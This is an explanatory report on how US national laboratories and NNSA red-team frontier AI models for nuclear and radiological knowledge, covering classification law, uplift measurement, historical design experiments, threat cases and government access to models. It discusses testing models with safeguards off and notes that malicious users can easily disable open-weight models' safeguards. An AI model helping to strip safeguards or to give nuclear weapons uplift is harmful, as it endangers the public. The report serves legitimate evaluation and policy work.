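# How US national laboratories test AI models for nuclear knowledge in classified settings

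## Who keeps US nuclear secrets and why AI models are tested for them

The US Department of Energy tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to find out whether they reveal nuclear or radiological information that could help someone build or use a weapon. It does this through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread, and through the national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors usually run. According to the Department's page *AI*, NNSA leads this testing for the whole US government.

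A company that builds such a model would like to know the result before anyone else does. It could in principle run the test itself, but it could not reliably grade the model's answers about nuclear weapons, because the law keeps many of the right answers secret from it.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced this problem when it assessed deep research, a model that browses the web and compiles reports. It gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, most on topics relevant to the spread of weapons, and a second set on expert and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Based on these tests, the company judged that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it had used no classified information, so it could not assess certain steps in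 weapons development, and it wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's general policy, also states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It has a three-tier scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but the two upper tiers name only biological and chemical threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that experts at a series of workshops in 2025 also complained that progress is hard without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum thinks, however, that a change of focus can avoid much of the problem.

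### The Department, NNSA and the weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy has the legal authority to decide which nuclear weapons information is secret for every US agency. In a test, it can therefore rule on whether a model's answer reveals secret information.

NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation prepares for and responds to nuclear incidents, and tries to stop terrorists and states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists are on call to find and disable a nuclear device. The branch whose work is most relevant to AI is the Office of Nuclear Threat Science. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, this branch studies improvised nuclear devices, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, and the weapons of states that are trying to acquire them. It also helps intelligence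 agencies spot worrying activity early. People with that background can judge what help from an AI model would matter to a particular group or state.

NNSA was concerned about the spread of weapons information before chatbots existed. Its archived page *Counterterrorism* lists "preventing non-essential dissemination" of design information on improvised devices as one task of an earlier programme. NNSA's *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats* (2021) lists AI among the technologies that may shorten the time it takes to develop a nuclear weapon. Wendin Smith, then head of the agency's counterterrorism office, told Axios for *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that NNSA's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

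Much of that expertise is in the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives in US weapons, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear components. NNSA says its assessment of improvised designs relies on the three laboratories' understanding of weapons physics. Their experts enable its counterterrorism office to characterise the range of devices available to a non-state actor (NNSA, 2022). According to NNSA's *Office of Counterterrorism*, other agencies use the same knowledge to identify unconventional threats and evaluate the security of nuclear facilities.

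We can only infer how the laboratories divide the work of testing a model. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore are the obvious choice to judge whether a statement about a nuclear explosive is correct. Sandia's engineers are well placed to judge whether a plan that looks sound on paper would produce a working device.

### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets are protected under a presidential order, but nuclear weapons secrets are protected by a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and are legally called Restricted Data. The term dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with which, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the sweeping controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All atomic information within the project had been "born classified", and Quist notes that officials gave little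 thought to classification principles until they wanted to release some of it.

The Act's definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has formally removed from the category.

Ordinary classified information, which the rules call National Security Information, becomes secret when an official decides that it needs protection, and a date or an event can end its secrecy automatically. By contrast, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as secret until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification has ruled on it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The Department's notice introducing the current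 rules, also titled *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), states that US Restricted Data is never automatically declassified.

The Director has to weigh several considerations before keeping new information secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists them:

- whether knowledgeable observers already know the information or could readily see it;
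- whether its release would expose US weapons to countermeasures, or help another state or a terrorist group towards a weapon;
- what release would do to foreign relations;
- what the public, the economy and government programmes would gain from openness.

If significant doubt remains, the Director may not classify the information. The same rules forbid using the category to hide lawbreaking or save an agency from embarrassment.

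They also set presumptions about what is secret. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, as are the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian power reactor technology are presumed open, but uranium enrichment is not. A single subject can therefore include both public and secret information. A general description of how a material production process works may be public while the details of one step are secret, and an outsider comparing two answers from a model may not be able to tell whether each is public or secret.

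Privately produced information can be Restricted Data too. The presidential order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas the Act covers "all data" on its subjects, whoever created it. A physicist with no government contract and no access to secrets could in principle write something that the government may classify. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such private work, and must do so in writing. The Department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details.

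This rule is uncomfortable for an AI company because its model may combine public facts in ways that no one has published. The regulations don't mention AI, but they apply to any person or company that generates information that may be Restricted Data, and they count electronic text as "matter", just as they count paper. It is unsettled whether a developer "generates" what its model writes in reply to a user's question.

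### Levels, clearances and the need to know

Restricted Data is a category, which identifies the law that makes a document secret. Documents also have a level, based on how secret they are, so a single report can be, for instance, Secret Restricted Data. The levels are shown below, from open to most closely held.

| Rung | What places nuclear information there | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Official release, or a subject the rules leave open | Anyone |
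| Controlled but unclassified | A government reason to limit circulation of information that is not secret in law | People with an official reason to have it |
| Confidential | Disclosure could cause undue risk to the common defence and security | Cleared people with a need to know |
| Secret | Disclosure could cause serious damage to national security | People with a high enough clearance and a need to know |
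| Top Secret | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security | People with a clearance for this level and a need to know |

The second level, information that is restricted but not secret, matters a good deal for AI. For example, the Department's classification guides give detailed instructions on what is secret. Some of the guides are not secret themselves, but the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, still limits them to people who need them. A company can receive this kind of information without turning its whole office into a secure facility. NNSA later wrote a list of warning signs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at a level that the company's staff could receive.

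A clearance is the government's finding, after vetting, that a person may have access to secrets up to a given level. To see any particular secret, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires it. For example, a laboratory scientist with a Top Secret clearance who works on detecting smuggled material is not entitled to see the design of a warhead.

Clearances for nuclear secrets are granted to individuals, and a company cannot get one on behalf of its staff. The Department issues access permits to firms, but under the Code of Federal Regulations each employee still needs personal authorisation to receive Restricted Data. Private firms licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can hold Secret and Confidential material once their premises have a security clearance. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations (1980) that governs these firms bars them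 from receiving Top Secret material. Some of an AI developer's employees could therefore be cleared, but they could not share what they learned with uncleared colleagues, which limits how much they could help a team decide how to train or release a model.

Hiring a retired weapons designer to mark the answers in the company's own office would not work either. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of published material that they suspect of being secret, because an informed comment can do more damage than the publication did by showing which of many claims is true. The rule concerns open literature, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answer, which would be more useful to a weapon builder if a cleared expert had confirmed it. People with access must stay silent even after a leak, because information disclosed without authorisation remains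 legally classified.

### What a model knows, and what testers try to measure

A language model gets most of its knowledge from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal values called parameters until the model can predict huge amounts of text. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, quotes OpenAI as saying that the data for two of its models came from the public internet, outside partners, and material that users and human trainers supplied or generated. Developers can filter such data before training, and OpenAI removed some sensitive content that might help the spread of nuclear and other such weapons before it trained its deep research model.

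A model can also reach conclusions that appeared nowhere in its training text by working through a problem in steps, and many models can look things up. The models described in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the report published with them, search the web and run code while answering. OpenAI therefore tested deep research in several settings, including with and without browsing. A high score with browsing may mean only that the model found the answer online.

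Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that there is much to find. According to the institute's summary of her argument, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, AI Now Institute, a model is only as good as its training data, and one that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to guard. This is a fair objection to the idea that chatbots hold secrets that could leak, but it goes too far if it assumes that public text contains no secrets. The classification rules state that the open literature may contain information that is still Restricted Data, and a model trained on the public web could absorb it without anyone noticing. A model might also arrive at secrets by reasoning from open science. How much a model can learn in either way is an empirical question that testers without security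 clearances cannot fully answer.

AI models are usually tested for nuclear knowledge by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system do what it should not. The testers pose as someone seeking weapons information, question the model, and judge its answers. The Future of Life Institute's profile *National Nuclear Security Administration* lists red-teaming as the way NNSA's counterterrorism office studies how AI affects nuclear threats. NNSA began such tests on Anthropic's models in 2024.

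Testers ultimately care about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. A correct answer from a model is not necessarily dangerous, because the same information may be in a library. Suppose that in a trial using a harmless stand-in task, 20 of 100 people with ordinary search tools succeed, compared with 26 of 100 similar people who also have the model. The measured uplift is six percentage points, though chance alone could easily produce that difference in groups of this size. If 20 people in each group had succeeded, the measured uplift would be zero, even if the model had answered every question correctly.

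The result also depends on the baseline. On OpenAI's scale, a model in the lowest tier offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts. For the middle tier, the company compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model's help still counts even if other recent models already give the same help.

### Work that resembles this testing

NNSA also uses AI in its own weapons work, which is separate from testing what a model reveals. The Department lists simulating the stockpile faster and optimising weapon designs among its uses of AI. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it developed with AI and 3D printing. OpenAI has installed its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. The users in such projects are government staff and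 contractors with a legitimate task, and the main question is whether the model helps them.

Other researchers study what models advise on nuclear policy, such as whether a state in a crisis should threaten to use its weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 such scenarios, which had no correct answers. They could publish the scenarios and responses in full because neither required secret information.

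## What an AI model could add to a nuclear or radiological threat

How much a model helps someone build or use a weapon depends on what that person already has. A government with reactors and trained engineers needs different help from a small group with no material and no specialists. A model that saves the government a year may be useless to the group, so testers need to decide whose chances of success they are measuring.

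*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study for the US Congress, describes several kinds of terrorist threat. A group might set off a weapon that a state built, make its own device from stolen material, scatter radioactive material or expose people to it, or attack a nuclear facility. The study does not cover state weapons programmes, but NNSA's work does. Stealing a weapon or its material requires getting into a guarded site, so this section groups theft with sabotage. It considers four cases: state weapons programmes, terrorist-built nuclear devices, radiological attacks, and theft or sabotage at nuclear sites.

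### Four cases and their obstacles

A state that wants nuclear weapons has to produce the material and find people who can do the work. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to such states, but no exodus followed. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that states that built weapons or made real progress almost always relied on their own scientists, and sent many of the first generation abroad to learn. South Africa sent people to American and European laboratories for training in peaceful nuclear technology, then used their skills in its weapons programme.

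A model could shorten that training, or replace some of it. It would also make the programme harder to notice, because a state that can teach its engineers at home sends fewer of them abroad, and Carrigan wants governments to watch for that travel. But a model can't replace an industrial plant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a mathematical study of how AI might affect the spread of weapons to states, assumes that AI quickly shortens design work, while material production and the laws of physics set hard limits. This assumption isn't evidence, but it fits the history.

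For a non-state group that wants a nuclear device, the material is a much bigger obstacle. States control almost all weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise, so a group would need a state's help, a failure of the state's controls or the state's collapse, according to the National Academies. Its committee did not expect such an attack soon, although it thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern weapon is probably beyond any such group, but that a group might manage a crude device with public information. If they are right, a model would mainly reduce the number or skill of the specialists a group needs.

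Radioactive material for a dirty bomb is easier to get than material for a nuclear device, because industry and commerce use it widely. For this reason, the National Academies committee thought terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb. Such an attack would kill far fewer people, but it could do serious economic damage and frighten many more. The technical obstacles were already lower before chatbots existed, so a model has less room to reduce them, but more people could make use of a little help.

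Someone attacking a nuclear facility has to overcome guards, barriers, computer security and their own ignorance of the particular site. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and carrying out the plan. Most of the experts they consulted expected a model to help mainly with the first two, by gathering and combining more public information than a person could digest. An attacker would probably still have to get inside the highest-risk sites. Some experts also pointed out that earlier software could already sift large amounts of data, so it is uncertain how much of this help is new.

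### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known attempt to measure how much public knowledge would help a bomb designer took place at Livermore in the 1960s, when US officials were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. According to the declassified records quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapon had to be good enough to "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

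The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, has reconstructed the experiment's history. It began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took three and required about three person-years of labor in total.

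The physicists could use the open literature and get unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. They still needed clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, later explained that the laboratory wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

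By the end of 1966 the team had a final design, which went through a "hypothetical test" the following April. Dobson and Selden then toured government offices and laboratories to brief officials, without knowing whether the design would have worked. After the last briefing at Livermore, Frank finally told them, as Dobson remembered it, that "it would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

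Outsiders cannot easily judge how firm that verdict is, because officials treated the experiment's success as unclassified but nearly everything else about it as secret. The Department of Energy released only part of the report, in 1995, after a request by the National Security Archive. The Nuclear Museum calls the experiment's outcome unknown and reports that the physicists inferred their success partly from their audiences' reactions. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, wrote a critique, most of which is still secret. In one passage that has been released, they observed that the team had picked the more scientifically interesting of two approaches, whereas a government in a hurry might have preferred the quicker one.

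The team produced a weapon design on paper, which supports a narrower claim than the experiment's official conclusion that a state with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The team never had to obtain material or build anything, and it assumed that its imaginary country had the necessary laboratories, factories and workshops. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant for making the material would cost about $60 million, plus roughly $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, which is far more than the cost of two or three physicists.

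The experiment was also limited as a test of uplift because it had only one team and no comparison group, and the team was not typical. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research.

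People of that calibre succeeded without a model. A model might have saved them much of the three years, but it could not have made the difference between failure and success. Suppose that, on a harmless stand-in task, 9 out of 10 expert teams succeed with or without a model, while a model raises the success rate of weaker teams from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. A test that recruited only experts would show no uplift in the success rate and would miss the weaker teams, which the model helped most.

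### Skill that nobody wrote down

A sociological study published three decades later seems to point the other way. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, so if the designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A later generation could recover them but would have to repeat much of the original work.

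The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected bomb design to be easy once they had the material, but Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

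In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis notes that when the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices failed. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982. The blueprints seem to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

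None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore's first designers were trying something different from Los Alamos, so they were partly inventing rather than copying. Still, in each case, people who had a good description of a weapon needed to do much more work to build one that functioned.

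The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this. Its physicists showed that excellent people could produce a plausible design from public sources, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were mostly concerned with turning a design into a weapon. Frank himself told his audiences that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to pass on than blueprints. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is therefore stronger for state arsenals than for the improvised devices that worry counterterrorism officials.

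Unlike a library or a stolen blueprint, a language model can answer its user's questions. It can explain a difficult source, correct a mistake and suggest what to do next. Explanation is the least new of these abilities. The Livermore team managed without explanations but spent a long time reading, and a less able team might have given up.

A model's ability to correct its user's mistakes is more interesting. Livermore went to great lengths to stop its experts from showing, even by a facial expression, whether an idea was good, because that would have spoiled the experiment. A model that tells its user which of two ideas is wrong provides the feedback those experts withheld. This helps only if the model is right, and a confident wrong answer could set a group back months. Critics who argue that a model without secret training data has nothing to reveal would expect many wrong answers.

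How far a model can go beyond explicit knowledge depends on what kind of tacit knowledge a task requires. MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for a machine that works mostly with words. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, before they traced the fault to a small oversight by the assembly technicians. They had plenty of documents, but finding the cause by trial and error probably took weeks. Once they had found it, anyone could have explained it in a sentence. A model might help with this kind of problem by suggesting possible causes from a description of what went wrong.

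Dennis reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people in the United States had the necessary judgement. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were emphatic in telling MacKenzie and Spinardi that their huge simulation programs had not removed the need for that judgement. This suggests that better software may not replace experience, but the lesson only partly applies to today's AI models. A simulation only calculates what a design will do, while an AI model can also discuss the user's reasoning and explain where a plan is likely to go wrong.

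Tacit knowledge also becomes less of an obstacle over time, with or without AI. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first only certain gifted technicians could make work and which laboratories now buy a machine to do. He concludes that missing experience is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper for a state programme. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond, so a model that saved a determined state two years could do a great deal of harm, even if the state would eventually have succeeded without it.

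### The case for starting with the material

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held a series of workshops for AI developers and nuclear security specialists with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The specialists said the two most severe outcomes were theft of material that could go into a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. In its January 2026 update, the Forum calls access to high-quality material the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor, a greater obstacle than hazardous knowledge.

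Because the theft of material comes earlier in the chain than weapons development, the Forum concludes that researchers can study the physical and computer security of facilities instead of weapons development, and so avoid much of the need for weapons secrets. It expects AI to speed up existing threats rather than create new ones, by improving how attackers gather information, plan and deceive staff. It also suggests that stress-testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on the abilities of AI models.

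This answer has considerable merit because locked-up material stays out of reach whichever model a thief uses. That includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Case Lackner and Kara note that a malicious user can easily disable these models' safeguards, so they expect the nuclear security community to carry most of the burden. The National Academies committee, which had no stake in the AI industry's answer, likewise called denying access to weapons, material and facilities the key to preventing nuclear terrorism.

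AI companies have a stake in this conclusion because it moves much of the work from them to nuclear operators. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, paid for the workshops and employs Kara as a safety manager. This interest is a reason to check how much of the problem the conclusion covers, but not a reason to reject it.

The Forum's update covers only the security of civilian materials and facilities. It doesn't claim to cover states, which can make their own material. A company that followed only the Forum's advice would not learn whether its model could help a state's weapons designers.

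Even if material is the main bottleneck for non-state groups, a model could still increase the risk they pose. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 100 chance of getting material and a 1 in 10 chance of turning it into a device, so its overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that doubled the group's chance of turning material into a device would raise the overall chance to 2 in 1,000, which is still low but twice what it was. Better guards could cancel the increase by halving the chance of getting material, but a government would only know it needed them if someone had measured the model's effect.

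The two chances may not be independent either. The National Academies committee worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material. If a model made a device look feasible and twice as many groups tried, the expected number of successes in this example would double again.

The Forum's proposal would still run into secrecy. The Forum acknowledges that much of the information about security procedures, weak points and threat scenarios at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for developers to design realistic tests. Evaluators would need other people's security plans instead of weapons secrets. This may well be an easier problem, since an evaluator can invent a fictional site, but it hasn't been solved.

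The Frontier Model Forum's next steps include agreeing on threat scenarios with governments and designing tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a standing programme that is broader than the update and covers nuclear and radiological threats in general. The Forum will publish material from the programme only after experts have reviewed it, because even a paper about prevention could give someone harmful ideas.

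### What to measure in each case

Because the obstacles differ from case to case, a single score for "nuclear knowledge" would hide most of the important information. The earlier evidence suggests that each case needs its own comparison and measure.

| Case | Compare the model's user with | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| State programme | Trained engineers who have their own libraries, software and foreign contacts | Time and failed attempts saved, and any help that goes beyond the open literature |
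| Group seeking a nuclear device | A small team with ordinary search tools and no weapons specialist | Whether less able people complete steps that used to require a specialist, and whether the model catches their mistakes |
| Group seeking to spread radioactive material | People with little training and ordinary search tools | Whether more of them reach a workable plan, and whether they get there faster |
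| Theft or sabotage at a facility | A team with the same public records and older data-analysis software | Whether security specialists rate the team's plan against a fictional site as more likely to succeed |

A model that correctly answers textbook questions adds very little to a state's weapons program, because the state's engineers already know the answers. Testers would learn more from hard problems on which a competent team gets stuck. They should record how long the team takes with and without the model, since a lack of tacit knowledge may do no more than delay a state by months or years.

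When testing what a model adds for non-state groups, the choice of participants matters more than the difficulty of the questions. The Livermore physicists were too skilled to represent a typical group. A modern version of the experiment would use people of ordinary ability, a harmless task that requires similar skills, and a comparison group without the model. It should keep Livermore's rule against visibly reacting to participants' ideas, so that they learn whether they are right only from the model or their own work.

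Some of the tasks should involve physical work as well as writing. If people with the model write better plans but do no better at the physical work, tacit knowledge is still an obstacle. Improvement in both would mean the model had conveyed some of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought only people could pass on.

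## How the government gets access to the models

To run these tests, NNSA needs a copy of the model, or at least a way to use it on a computer approved for classified information. No federal statute specifically requires a developer to provide either. Presidents have told the Department of Energy to test models, but the Department has had to find developers willing to take part.

### What presidents have ordered

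The first instruction came in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for tools that evaluate AI models (Federal Register, 2023). At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce output that poses a nuclear, proliferation, biological or chemical threat, or a threat to infrastructure or energy security. The Secretary also had to develop guardrails against such output, and could do this work only to protect against these threats. The Department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its budget allowed.

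The order also required the developers of the largest models to give the government information, including the results of their own red-teaming, but it did not require them to hand over a model. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the results they had to disclose covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication, but not nuclear weapons. So although the Department of Energy had to build nuclear tests, it had no power to obtain a model to use them on.

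Anthropic volunteered one. In April 2024, before the 270 days were up, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, as Axios reported that November.

The national security memorandum on AI that the White House (2024) issued on October 24, 2024 was far more specific. It set the Department, acting mainly through NNSA, three deadlines for nuclear and radiological risks:

- Within 120 days, it had to "seek to develop" the ability to test models quickly and systematically.
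- Within 180 days, it had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model at the right classification level.
- Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it had to send the president an assessment.

The testing facilities had to handle both classified and unclassified tests, and the classified ones could draw on Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats. NNSA was to build automated evaluations, update them regularly and give human red-teamers an interface for questioning a model. It also needed the technical and legal means to bring in government, open-weight and proprietary models quickly and securely. The evaluations had to cover models without significant changes and, where appropriate, models that the testers had fine-tuned (trained further) to perform better.

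Each yearly assessment had to summarise the findings for every model, recommend whether corrective action was needed, and state whether the test methods were adequate. The recommendations had to cover the protection of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The clause did not require a public version.

The Department only had to "seek to" develop its tests, whereas the National Security Agency, which got a similar task for cyberattacks, "shall develop" them. The 30-day limit would also start only once a developer had supplied a model.

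All three deadlines fell after President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, according to a note to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. The memorandum fulfilled a requirement of the order, according to the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, but it is a separate document. Revoking the order probably did not cancel the memorandum automatically, though it is unclear whether it still binds the Department.

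The Department of Energy seems to think it is still responsible for leading these tests for the whole government. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described this as the memorandum's main task, and in March 2026 the department still claimed the role on its AI page. It probably doesn't need the memorandum to examine a model that a developer offers. If the memorandum has lapsed, the country has lost the deadlines and the yearly report to the president that it required.

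The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 chose the Commerce Department's AI centre to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in nuclear and other weapons. For nuclear risks, the Department of Energy is the obvious partner. The plan also gave the department a role in developing the science of AI evaluation. However, the plan is a statement of policy and does not oblige developers to cooperate.

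In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government ask developers for up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. CIO Dive reports that companies may refuse. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected. The order covers models based on a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities, according to its text in the Federal Register. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at weapons physics could fall outside it.

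As of late 2026, the Department describes testing AI models for nuclear knowledge as its own role. The status of the memorandum supporting that role is uncertain, and the Department cannot compel a developer to supply a model.

### A bill to make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on September 29, 2025 that would give the Department that power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters). Nobody could release a covered model without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the programme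 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

For nuclear testing, access to the weights would be the biggest change. NNSA could run the model on its own machines, train it further and test what nuclear information it can produce with its safeguards removed, without asking the developer for a special version. The bill also calls for classified tests, red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

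The bill would not guarantee that models are tested for nuclear knowledge, because it never mentions nuclear weapons. The programme would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which include the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, loss of control over AI, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Most of these subjects are outside NNSA's expertise, and a department with a limited budget might spend most of it on them.

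The threshold is also a poor match for nuclear risk. A model trained with less computing power, but on well-chosen technical literature, could be more useful to a weapons programme than a much larger general-purpose model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

The bill has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed that referral as the latest action in the middle of 2026. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not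 act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election. Trump called the fear that AI would take over the world a hoax.

Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing "informally", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure it would continue.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has a rival bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety instead, so that the public can see the work and it isn't "buried inside the national security apparatus". This is a reasonable objection to sending every kind of AI test to the Department of Energy, but it is weaker for nuclear tests, because the answers couldn't be graded in public under any department. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the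 committee that holds the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, released her own framework, which also includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

There is no public sign that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has advanced since September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

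### Three routes to a model

Without a law, the government can get a model in three ways.

| Route | Version | Safeguards | Timing | Developers publicly known to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with NNSA | One that the developer supplies for a classified system | On or off, depending on what the developer agrees to supply | Whenever the developer supplies it; the first known test came after release | Anthropic; others may take part without publicity |
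| Agreement with the Commerce Department's AI centre | Often an unreleased model | On or off, depending on the agreement | Before release, and sometimes after | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI |
| Downloading an open-weight model | The same files that everyone else gets | Testers can remove them | After release | No agreement needed |

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing it with them off shows what knowledge it contains, which is also what a thief who stole the weights could extract. Only the developer can supply a proprietary model without its safeguards, so that kind of test depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

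Anthropic's agreement with NNSA is the best-documented example of the first route. Marina Favaro, who oversees the company's national security policy, told Wired that Anthropic had put "a then-frontier version of Claude" into a Top Secret environment for NNSA to test. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* quotes the interview, in which she also said that NNSA had since red-teamed successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and given the company feedback. The first tests could not have influenced the release of Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been publicly available since March 2024, but they could still inform the safeguards on later models.

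NNSA has also been adding classified computing space. In June 2026 it announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services as part of a wider digital modernisation (NNSA, 2026). In principle, a model could run on such a cloud alongside nuclear secrets, but only up to the Secret level, one below the environment Anthropic first used.

In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, hoping that any developer could use it to build similar safeguards with NNSA. OpenAI had reason to be interested because it could not fully assess its own models without the Department of Energy.

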